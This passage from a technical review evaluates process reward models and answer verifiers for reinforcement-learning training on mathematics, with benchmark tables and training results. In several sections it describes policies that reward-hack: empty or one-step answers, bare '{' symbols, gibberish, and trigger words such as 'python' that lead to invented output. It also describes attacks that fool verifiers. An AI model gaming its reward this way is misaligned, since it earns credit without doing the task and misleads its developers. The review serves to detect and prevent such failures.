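| Joint-supervised PRM | Human step labels and final answers | 61.5 | 73.6% | 63.1% |
| Supervised PRM | Human step labels | 56.6 | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| Conditional reward model, extended | Human step labels and final answers | 46.3 | 73.4% | 61.1% |
| Outcome-supervised value model | Final answers | 37.6 | 73.9% | 62.9% |
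| Pseudo-label PRM | Human step labels and its own predictions | 2.1 | 66.1% | 61.8% |
| Verifiable reward only | | | | 63.0% |
| Policy before training | | | | 59.2% |

ProcessBench and the training results rank 15 of the 21 pairs of PRMs the same way (Kendall's τ = 0.43). With only seven models, this agreement could easily be chance. The top three PRMs on ProcessBench are also the top three in training, but the two rankings differ below them. The PRM trained only on human step labels came fourth on ProcessBench and last in training, where the policy finished slightly below its starting accuracy. The outcome-supervised value model had a much lower F1 on ProcessBench, 37.6, but nearly matched the verifiable reward in training.

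Best-of-N predicted training results better in this comparison. It ranked 18 of the 21 pairs in the same order as training did, an agreement of 0.71, which just reaches the usual significance level. This advantage is less certain given a second set of results, in which Gan and colleagues compared their own PRM with six versions that had parts of its design or training removed. Across these seven, agreement with training was 0.43 for ProcessBench and 0.48 for best-of-N.

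The pseudo-label PRM almost completely failed to locate errors, yet the policy trained with it finished 2.6 points above its starting accuracy. The verifiable reward probably produced that gain, since training with that reward alone raised accuracy more. If the PRM had supplied the whole reward, the differences among the seven might have been much larger.

ProcessBench scores can also fail to reflect improvements that matter in training. Gan and colleagues kept the human step labels fixed and increased the number of solutions with final-answer labels in their PRM's training data from one to nine per step-labelled solution. Accuracy after reinforcement learning rose from about 63.2% to 65.8%, but the ProcessBench score hardly changed. Using a larger base model for the PRM improved both.

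Only the PRM developed by Gan and colleagues clearly beat the verifiable reward, and its 2.4-point lead comes entirely from AIME, a competition test. Accuracy on AIME was 38.9% with the PRM and 23.3% without it. On the other five test sets, accuracy averaged 70.7% with the PRM and 70.9% without it, and none of the seven PRMs beat the verifiable reward. This PRM acts only when every solution fails, so a gain on the hardest test is to be expected. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because AIME has few problems and the paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated training runs. Leaving out AIME does not change the order of the seven PRMs.

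Sharing a base model with the policy may also have affected how the PRMs ranked. Gan and colleagues' PRM and the policy both started from Qwen3-4B, while the PRM with the highest ProcessBench score started from an older Qwen model. However, the supervised PRM also started from Qwen3-4B and finished last, so sharing a base model does not guarantee a good result.

### Two PRMs that select equally well but train differently

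Gadetsky and colleagues compared two PRMs trained from the same base model on the same PRM800K solutions. One used the human labels, and the other used the unsupervised method described in the section on ProcessBench. In best-of-8 selection, their average accuracies on three test sets were 60.0% and 60.1%.

The team then used each PRM as the reward in PURE, with three policies and three runs per combination. The table gives average accuracy on the same three test sets. An asterisk means at least one run began reward hacking, in which case the team evaluated the last checkpoint before the hacking started.

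| Policy | Verifiable reward | PRM with human labels | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | No usable checkpoint | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | No usable checkpoint | 48.6%* |

With the human-labelled PRM, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy collapsed within the first 50 of 532 planned iterations. It began to return empty or nearly empty responses, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Best-of-8 results did not reveal this problem, because an untrained policy is unlikely to write an empty response among the eight candidates being compared.

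With the unsupervised PRM, both mathematics policies finished training without signs of hacking, but the general-purpose policy learned to hack the reward by writing one correct opening step and stopping. For the equation |2n − 7| = 3, for example, it wrote only that the two cases are 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and the PRM scored this step 0.99.

That score is reasonable, since the step is valid. A one-step solution like this would count as error-free under ProcessBench's labelling rule. The failure comes from using the lowest step score as the whole reward, which gives an unfinished solution full credit. This would happen even with a PRM that had a perfect benchmark score.

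Gadetsky and colleagues also investigated why the two PRMs failed differently. They trained a third PRM with ordinary supervised learning, but on labels generated by the unsupervised PRM. With this third PRM, the policy put its entire solution into a single step instead of producing empty responses. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method. Single-step solutions did less damage to the mathematics than empty responses, but they removed the step-by-step feedback that PRMs are meant to provide.

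Adding a verifiable reward on 10% of the data did not reliably prevent hacking. Hacking even began earlier in one set of runs with the human-labelled PRM and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The team suggests that a different weighting or a larger share of verified data might work better.

The study can't show whether ProcessBench would have predicted the difference, because it gives a ProcessBench score only for the unsupervised PRM. The Qwen team's PRM, trained on the same kind of human labels as the PRM that collapsed, scored higher than the unsupervised PRM, so the one that collapsed may well have scored higher too. In the most extreme published result, *Reward Under Attack* reports policies that received near-perfect rewards from PRMs while solving less than 4% of problems.

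### Where process rewards have helped

In their 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues gave three reasons for avoiding PRMs. First, general reasoning is hard to divide into well-defined steps. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more compute and complicates training. They still considered PRMs useful for ranking solutions and guiding search.

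Later experiments support the concern about hacking but not the conclusion that PRMs are unsuitable for training. Cheng and colleagues also considered hacking inevitable when a PRM supplies the only reward, but the two mathematics policies in the previous comparison finished training without reward hacking, though it might have appeared in a longer run. In the earlier Math-Shepherd experiments described in the first section, step rewards brought a larger gain than a single ORM score.

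Most recent successes keep the verifiable reward and give the PRM a limited role. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces PROGRS, which centres the scores of wrong solutions separately because a PRM may give high scores to fluent but wrong ones. If three wrong solutions to a problem score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, subtracting their mean leaves +0.1, 0 and −0.1. The PRM can still raise the reward of the better attempts, but not of wrong solutions as a group.

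PROGRS also gives less weight to unstable PRM scores. The policy's single-attempt accuracy improved consistently across several mathematics benchmarks. When the developers removed parts of the method, they found the gains came from the centring and weighting rather than from adding process rewards as such. This suggests that how a developer uses a PRM can matter as much as which PRM they choose.

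*PRPO* (2026) combines outcome rewards with step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Trained this way on 12,000 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned faster and reached a higher accuracy than with the baseline methods. Two ways of scaling the process rewards reached 64.4% and 64.0% on MATH. The researchers stopped training early, which is sensible in practice, but it is therefore unclear whether the gain would have lasted.

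Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has one of the highest ProcessBench scores of any standard PRM, and it was used successfully in *PRPO*. But Gan and colleagues used the same PRM with a different training method and gained only 0.3 points over the verifiable reward. To find out whether a better benchmark score brings a larger gain, a study would have to train the same policy with several PRMs and repeat each run with different random seeds.

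### What to check before a full training run

A developer can test for several of these issues without training anything. They first sample about eight solutions per problem from the intended policy and score them with the PRM. The spread of scores within each problem shows how strong the training signal will be, and comparing the scores with the final answers shows how much of that spread separates correct solutions from wrong ones. For problems the policy never solves, people or a strong critic need to judge separately whether the PRM scores better steps higher.

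Next, the developer can score outputs that the policy rarely produces now but might learn to produce. These include an empty response and a correct solution that is cut off after its first step, contains repeated steps, or is written as a single long step. The step scores should be combined by the same rule as in training, because a sum and a minimum fail on different outputs. If an empty or unfinished response earns as much as a complete correct solution, the reward needs another condition, such as a check of the final answer.

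A short training run can then test what remains. When hacking began in the runs by Gadetsky and colleagues, the reward and the KL divergence rose suddenly and response length dropped sharply. Monitoring should also include accuracy on held-out problems, since a rising reward alone is not evidence of progress. Frequent checkpoints matter too, because the team saved one every 50 iterations and some runs had collapsed before the first.

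## Testing the verifiers that check final answers

A verifiable reward replaces a preference score with a comparison between a solution's final answer and a reference answer. The answer verifier can err in two ways: a false rejection gives no reward for a correct answer, and a false acceptance gives full reward for a wrong one. (A flawed solution with a correct answer counts as correct here.)

### One answer in two notations

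*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a trigonometry problem that shows how verifiers differ. The problem asks for β, given that α and β are acute angles with sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10. The reference answer is π/4, and the policy's answer is 45°, which is the same angle.

A rule-based verifier uses hand-written rules to compare the two answers. The simplest verifiers mostly match strings, so they reject "45°" when the reference answer is "π/4". Others parse the mathematical notation, which helps with pairs such as 1/2 and 0.5, but they still reject 45° unless they have a rule for converting degrees to radians.

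A model-based verifier is a language model that receives both answers and sometimes the problem. On this example, a small DeepSeek model multiplies 45 by π/180, gets π/4, and accepts the answer.

A hybrid verifier applies the rules first and calls the model only when they reject an answer. Here the rules reject 45° and the model then accepts it. The rules would have accepted π/4 without calling the model. This order saves compute and recovers some correct answers that the rules reject. But the model can't overturn an acceptance, so a hybrid accepts at least as many wrong answers as its rules do alone.

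Settings can matter as much as the type of verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an audit that tested four configurations of common mathematics verifiers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and two configurations of the same library gave different verdicts on about half. The audit also found a verifier that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger, probably because it allows a small relative error.

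### What errors do to the reward

As in the section on best-of-N selection, let t (the true-positive rate, or recall) and f be the shares of correct and wrong answers that the scorer accepts, and p the policy's share of correct solutions. Correct solutions contribute tp to the average reward and wrong ones contribute f(1 − p), so the expected observed reward is

tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

Suppose a verifier accepts 86% of correct answers (t = 0.86) and 1% of incorrect ones (f = 0.01). If the share of correct answers (p) rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the average observed reward rises from 0.265 to 0.350, a gain of 0.085 instead of 0.10.

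If t and f stay fixed and t is larger than f, the observed reward rises only when p rises. The errors then multiply the training signal by t − f (Youden's J), which weakens it without changing which policy is best. If t equals f, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if t is smaller than f, training favours wrong answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* and use it to correct the reward, as described below.

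Two verifiers with the same t − f can give signals of different strength, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of solutions. The table compares two invented verifiers on a hard problem that the policy solves 5% of the time. The last row assumes a large group.

| | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct answers (t) | 70% | 100% |
| Accepts wrong answers (f) | 0% | 30% |
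| t − f | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 100% | 15% |
| Gap between correct and wrong solutions after normalization | 3.8 | 1.5 |

A perfect verifier would give a gap of 4.6. The lenient verifier does worse because it accepts many wrong answers, which increases the standard deviation. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, both verifiers would give a gap of about 1.5. This may help explain the results of a coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe. With t − f held at 0.3, a policy finished at 16.0% when most verifier errors were false rejections and at 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% when the verifier made no errors.

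### When the policy can exploit the errors

The argument that errors only weaken the signal fails if the false positive rate f depends on what the policy writes. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 1% of ordinary wrong ones, but 24% of responses containing only the symbol "{". (One small model that Huang and colleagues tested accepted "{" at about this rate.) A policy that tries to solve the problems and succeeds on a fraction p of them gets an average reward of 0.01 + 0.94p, while one that always writes "{" gets 0.24. Writing "{" therefore gets more reward whenever the policy solves fewer than about 24% of the problems. A test before training would have put f at 1%, because the starting policy almost never answers with a bare symbol.

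In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how such errors affect training in a controlled setting. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the true answer, and deliberately introduced errors into the verifier.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
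| Rejects correct answers written with a common formula marker | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the true one | Stalls below the level of clean training |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the level of clean training |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

The false rejections did little lasting harm because the policy learned to avoid the formula marker and then received correct rewards. With near misses, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so nearly all responses earned the same reward and the policy had little left to learn from.

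The two trigger words had different effects because of what the policy wrote after them. A policy can write "Certainly" and then do the arithmetic correctly, so rewarding the word neither encourages nor discourages correct work. The word "python" led the policy to write code that it could not run and then invent the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a clean verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" trigger and 0.6% with the "python" trigger.

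The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides caused only a plateau, despite its higher error rate. The outcome depended more on how much reward the trigger brought and how often the policy produced it before training. Training rarely reinforces a trigger that the policy never writes, so a verifier that is safe with one policy may be unsafe with another.

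### How often rules reject correct answers

To test real verifiers, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and generated two responses to each problem. GPT-4o labelled the 8,000 final answers, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The table gives the recall of three rule-based verifiers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model.

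| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86%, but that figure matches only the VERL verifier, which relies mainly on string matching. The other two verifiers should produce about half as many false rejections.

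The precision of all three was about 99% or higher, meaning that nearly every answer they accepted was correct. But precision also depends on how often the policy is right. If a verifier with 86% recall has 99% precision on a policy that is right half the time, it accepts about 0.9% of wrong answers. On problems that the policy solves only 5% of the time, its precision would fall to 84%. Precision measured on a strong model's responses may therefore overstate precision early in training.

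Recall also falls as policies get stronger. The Hugging Face verifier accepted an average of 92% of correct answers from two DeepSeek reasoning models, a much lower share than it accepted from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that the stronger models solve problems with more complex answers, which the rules handle badly. On WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that includes physics and finance, recall was between 35% and 58%.

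Adding a model recovered some of the correct answers that the rules had rejected. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B rechecked the answers rejected by the Hugging Face rules, average recall rose from 93% to 96%, and precision fell from 99.5% to 98.0%. When the model judged every answer alone, its recall was only 76%, because it sometimes reasoned at length and then rejected a straightforward match.

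### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

Two groups published answer-verifier benchmarks called VerifyBench in 2025, so a "VerifyBench score" is ambiguous without the authors' names. The *VerifyBench* by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) covers mathematics, logic and general reasoning. It pairs each of 1,000 questions with one correct and one incorrect response, giving 2,000 items split evenly among numbers, expressions, multiple-choice answers and short strings. At least two people labelled every item.

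VerifyBench-Hard contains 1,000 responses on which five language models split three to two about correctness, and 291 of these responses are correct.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, fine-tuned | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-3B, fine-tuned | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| Math-Verify, rule-based | 67.0% | 76.0% |
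| Rejecting every answer | 50.0% | 70.9% |

On the hard set, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B are barely more accurate than a program that rejects everything. Qwen3-32B's low score is partly a result of how Yan and colleagues selected the items, because they used disagreement among five models and Qwen3-32B was one of them. If those five models gave the same verdicts again, two or three of them would be right on each item, and their average accuracy would be between 40% and 60%. The measured average was 61%, just above that range. The five models' scores on the hard set are therefore not comparable with those of other models.

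Math-Verify, the Hugging Face verifier under another name, scored low mostly because of the answer types. It scored 85.6% on numbers and 75.6% on expressions, but 55.0% on multiple-choice answers and 51.6% on strings, where guessing gives 50%. Assuming it accepts almost no wrong answers, it probably accepts only about 60% of the correct ones even on numbers and expressions. That is far below its recall in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The benchmark includes types of expression, such as equations and matrices, in equal or fixed proportions, while most answers in a training set are probably simpler.

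Without the reference answer, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. The best reward model that scores solutions without a reference did no better, picking the correct response in 78.0% of the pairs. With the reference, a model can compare two expressions instead of solving the problem. The errors that remained with the reference included rejecting a list because its values were in a different order and failing to simplify an expression before comparing it.

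Another benchmark called *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote one response to each question, averaging 4,553 tokens, and 45% of the responses are correct. Li and colleagues gave each verifier either the extracted final answer or the full response, and limited its output to either 8 or about 4,000 tokens. Several reasoning models got no score with the 8-token limit because they reached it before giving a verdict.

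With full responses and the longer limit, Qwen3-14B, a general model, had an accuracy of 91.1% and a recall of 93.7%. The fine-tuned verifier xVerify-9B-C had similar accuracy (90.9%) but lower recall (88.7%). It did worst in mathematics, where it accepted between 54% and 65% of the correct answers, depending on the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that specialized verifiers tend to be too strict and general models too lenient.

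Accuracy can hide large differences. On mathematics with full responses, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy under both limits. The published percentages imply that 362 of the 999 mathematics responses are correct, so f can be calculated.

| Limit on the verdict | Accuracy | t | f | t − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 78.2% | 92% | 30% | 0.62 |
| About 4,000 tokens | 77.9% | 48% | 5% | 0.43 |

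The model accepted too many wrong answers with the short limit and rejected too many correct ones with the long limit. If the errors were random, the verdicts from the short limit would give a stronger signal on problems of medium difficulty. But they also include far more false acceptances that a policy could exploit.

### Better static scores and worse training

Huang and colleagues tested whether more accurate verifiers train better policies by training Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with four different verifiers. Three were hybrids, each combining the same Hugging Face rules with a different 1.5-billion-parameter model. The precision and recall in the table are for answers that the rules rejected. The last column is the average accuracy on six test sets at the best checkpoint. Before training, the policy's average accuracy was 41.0%.

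| Model behind the rules | Precision | Recall | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | 57.3% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 73% | 62% | 55.6%, with reward hacking |
| General-verifier | 90% | 86% | 57.0% |

The unmodified DeepSeek model was the least accurate of the three, but the policy trained with it did best, 2.3 points ahead of the one trained with rules alone. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from AIME and Minerva Math. Training took 25.7% longer.

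R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is the same DeepSeek model after fine-tuning on about 20,000 verification examples. It was more accurate on the fixed test, but after about 450 training iterations the policy began to earn rewards by writing a single character such as "{" or long strings of gibberish. The observed reward jumped, while the reward that GPT-4o would have given fell steeply. The 55.6% in the table comes from the best checkpoint, so it does not reflect the later collapse.

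The same pattern appeared on other data. On Skywork-OR1, the policy reached 58.7% accuracy when trained with rules alone, 60.6% with General-verifier, and 55.5% with the fine-tuned DeepSeek model. On the science data, where the rules miss more than half of the correct answers, the policy trained with General-verifier scored 3.6 points higher than the one trained with the rules, while the policy trained with the fine-tuned DeepSeek model finished slightly below its starting accuracy.

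General-verifier is also fine-tuned, so fine-tuning does not always lead to hacking. But the experiment shows that a gain in static accuracy can come with a weakness that a fixed set of ordinary answers won't reveal. PRMs have the same problem, as the previous section described.

Yan and colleagues found a closer match between static scores and training results. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five verifiers, and those with higher VerifyBench scores produced larger gains. The verifiers ranged from 61% to 95% in accuracy, a much wider range than most people choosing a verifier would consider, and none was a language model fine-tuned for verification. As with reward models in best-of-N, a benchmark can separate very poor verifiers from good ones without predicting how the good ones rank.

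Their weakest judges even made the policy worse, which random errors should not do. Half of the items in their benchmark are correct, so t − f equals twice the accuracy minus 1. This is 0.22 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the least accurate judge they used in training. A positive value predicts slow learning, not a decline. The policy probably got worse because the weak judges' errors depend on the response, or because the judges made more errors on the training problems than on the benchmark.

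### Which verifiers are easier to fool

Huang and colleagues also attacked verifiers with 13 kinds of worthless answers, including empty symbols, gibberish and phrases asserting that the answer is correct. Generative verifiers, which write text before the verdict, were generally easier to fool than discriminative ones, which output only the verdict. Larger models tended to be more robust but could still be fooled. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading phrases can influence what a generative verifier writes, and that training on verdicts alone teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features.

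They then trained a policy using rule-based checks followed by xVerify-3B, a discriminative verifier. The observed reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and accuracy on AIME was highest in the final steps. However, all the discriminative verifiers in the comparison come from the xVerify family, so their training data could explain some of the difference.

A direct attack can also reveal a weakness that a training run misses. The unmodified DeepSeek model was vulnerable to several of the attacks, but the policy trained against it did not exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to find the exploits. A successful run with a weak policy therefore does not show that the verifier is safe for training a stronger one.

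### Correcting for known error rates

If t and f are known, a developer can correct the reward instead of the verifier. Cai and colleagues propose two methods. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

(r − f) ÷ (t − f).

For t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct answer earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, so the average matches the true reward. But when t − f is small, dividing by it magnifies random variation in the rewards.

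The forward correction needs only t. It gives accepted answers a weight of 1 − t (0.2 in this example) and rejected answers a weight of −t (−0.8). Correct answers then receive an average weight of 0, and wrong ones −0.7. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the expected update, so the expected update is the same as with the true reward scaled by 0.7.

GRPO's normalization cancels any constant added to all rewards or multiplied by them, so neither correction has any effect if applied before it. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the policy update. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. If so, tuning the learning rate might achieve much of the same gain.

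To estimate t during training, the method uses a small language model to recheck a random sample of the answers the rules rejected. Suppose the rules accept 40 of 100 answers, and the model checks 6 of the 60 rejected ones and accepts 1. Scaling 1 in 6 up to all 60 suggests about 10 false rejections, so t is about 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. The estimate assumes that the rules accept no wrong answers and that the model makes no mistakes.

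Cai and colleagues trained four policies on real verifier errors. The table gives average accuracy on six test sets.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rules | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Language model only | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rules, then language model | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
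| Rules, language model and forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat the rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Without the correction, letting the language model overturn the rules' rejections did worse than the rules alone for three of the four policies, even though a similar hybrid helped Huang and colleagues. Whether a hybrid helps evidently depends on which model reviews the rejections and how the developer uses it.

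The language model did worst as the only source of reward. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates from the same group's work that are consistent with this result. On MATH-500, the rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so t − f is 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so t − f is 0.50.

Both corrections assume that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected. Cai and colleagues tested them without this assumption by deliberately rejecting 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Training without a correction lowered the policy's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The corrections may still fail when the verifier's errors follow the policy's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a model's own wrong answers as references, in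 which the forward correction did not help even with the true error rates. They also found no test of either correction against false acceptances that a policy can exploit.

### How much noise matters

Researchers disagree about how accurate a verifier has to be. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, argue that training can tolerate substantial noise. They trained models to write short Python programs and flipped test results at random. When they flipped the results of all the programs for a problem at once, average performance stayed within 1 percentage point of training without noise at noise rates up to 20%, and fell by 2 points at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the loss at that rate could be more than 1 point.

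Flipping the rewards of individual programs did more damage than flipping those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, individual flips lowered the best score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy from 0.900 to 0.864, while group flips lowered it to 0.891. The case where all eight solutions to a problem are wrong suggests why. Flipping the whole group gives every solution the same reward, so GRPO makes no update. Individual flips at 10% reward some but not all of the solutions 57% of the time, and the policy then learns from pure noise.

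In the same study, real verifiers varied more in their effect than the deliberately added noise did. The policy reached 0.871 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter model that predicted test results, but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each result comes from a single run on code, and Plesner and colleagues left out mathematics because earlier results in that area conflict.

Some of those conflicts appear in the survey by Gupta and Joshi. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. In another, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. When the model's own wrong answers were used as references, the loss grew from 1.5 points at 10% noise to 9.8 at 100%.

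Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are compatible if random errors are separated from systematic ones. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a policy can trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that a policy cannot turn into a reward reduce accuracy gradually or have limited effects. This account fits the controlled experiments by Egashira and colleagues and explains why there is no single tolerable error rate.

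It is unclear whether random errors lower final accuracy or only delay it. Egashira and colleagues found little effect on the final level at moderate error rates, while Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors do lower it when training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty. By the formula in the previous section, full optimization with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) with a perfect verifier and by exp((t − f)/β) with random errors. If the starting policy solves a problem 10% of the time and β = 0.25, accuracy reaches 86% with a perfect verifier but only 45% when t − f = 0.5, however long training lasts. With β = 0.001, both reach nearly 100%, and only the training speed differs.

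Gupta and Joshi note that researchers also differ on how to choose a verifier, with some recommending high precision and others the largest t − f. The comparison of strict and lenient verifiers above favours precision on hard problems. The risk of reward hacking also favours precision, because a policy can learn to avoid false rejections, whereas training rewards it for repeating false acceptances.

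Much of the evidence is also weaker because it comes from one model family. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen some of the test problems during pretraining, though researchers still dispute the cause. A claim that a verifier works despite its errors is more convincing if it comes with a random-reward baseline and results for a second model family.

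### Measuring a verifier on the policy's own answers

Since t and f can change during training, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the policy's own outputs at the start and the end, and tracking a more trustworthy reward alongside the one used for training. A developer can do this with little effort by checking a sample of accepted answers at every checkpoint, by hand or with a stronger model. If 2% of accepted answers exploit the verifier, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of containing at least one. The developer also needs to sample rejected answers, because a fall in recall can't be detected from accepted answers alone.

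Occasional access to a reliable verifier can also limit the damage. In the arithmetic experiments, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed when the true verifier was used at every tenth step, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger, so the hacking could return if a developer later removed the true verifier.

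## Testing reward models where the final answer does not settle correctness

Answer verifiers are insufficient in two cases. Proofs often have no short answer to compare with a reference, and some solutions reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, as about half of the correct-answer solutions in ProcessBench's Omni-MATH subset do. In both cases, a person or program has to judge the reasoning itself.

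A policy that is good at finding answers can still be poor at writing proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) tested models on 400 olympiad problems with short answers and on 30 hard problems that required full proofs, which experts graded. Grok 4 answered 73.1% of the short-answer problems correctly but earned only 18.6% of the marks for proofs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.8% and 3.8%. The two sets contain different problems, so difficulty probably explains part of the gap.

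### What Hard2Verify contains

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for judging the individual steps of solutions. Its 80 problems come from olympiads and similar competitions and were all published between July 2024 and July 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem without tools. Removing badly formed outputs left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Of these solutions, 78.5% were to open-ended problems.

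The team employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators could consult the official solutions. Each solution went through one round of labelling, which took 90 minutes on average, and three of review, which took 63. The published percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

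A step counts as correct only if it contains no calculation error, follows from earlier correct steps, and cites only theorems whose conditions hold. A proof that omits a case has no faulty line to mark, so annotators mark the step that states the conclusion.

### Labels after the first error

Hard2Verify also counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier error. Consider this invented proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n:

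1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers.
2. Exactly one of three consecutive integers is even, so the product is divisible by 2.
3. One of three consecutive integers is divisible by 3, so the product is divisible by 3.
4. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, the product is divisible by 6.

Step 2 is wrong, because 2, 3 and 4 include two even numbers. ("At least one" would be correct.)

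| Step | First-error labelling | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | No label | Correct |
| 4 | No label | Wrong |

Step 3 does not use step 2, so it remains correct. Step 4 follows from the steps before it and its conclusion is true, but it relies on step 2.

This rule has a large effect on the scores. Hard2Verify has 780 wrong steps in 158 flawed solutions, so 622 (80%) come after a solution's first error. A PRM that finds every first error but judges later steps only by whether they follow from the previous lines could miss most of the wrong steps. Its developer might still prefer that behaviour, for example to show a student which lines need changing.

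### How judges scored on Hard2Verify

The benchmark has three tasks for a judge: labeling every step, deciding whether the whole solution is correct, and naming the first wrong step. For the second task, Pandit and colleagues derive the verdict from the step labels, rejecting the solution if any step is rejected. F1 has the same formula as in ProcessBench.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged | Whole-solution F1 | First-error F1 |
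|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93.1% | 57.3% | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 33.6 | 21.3 |
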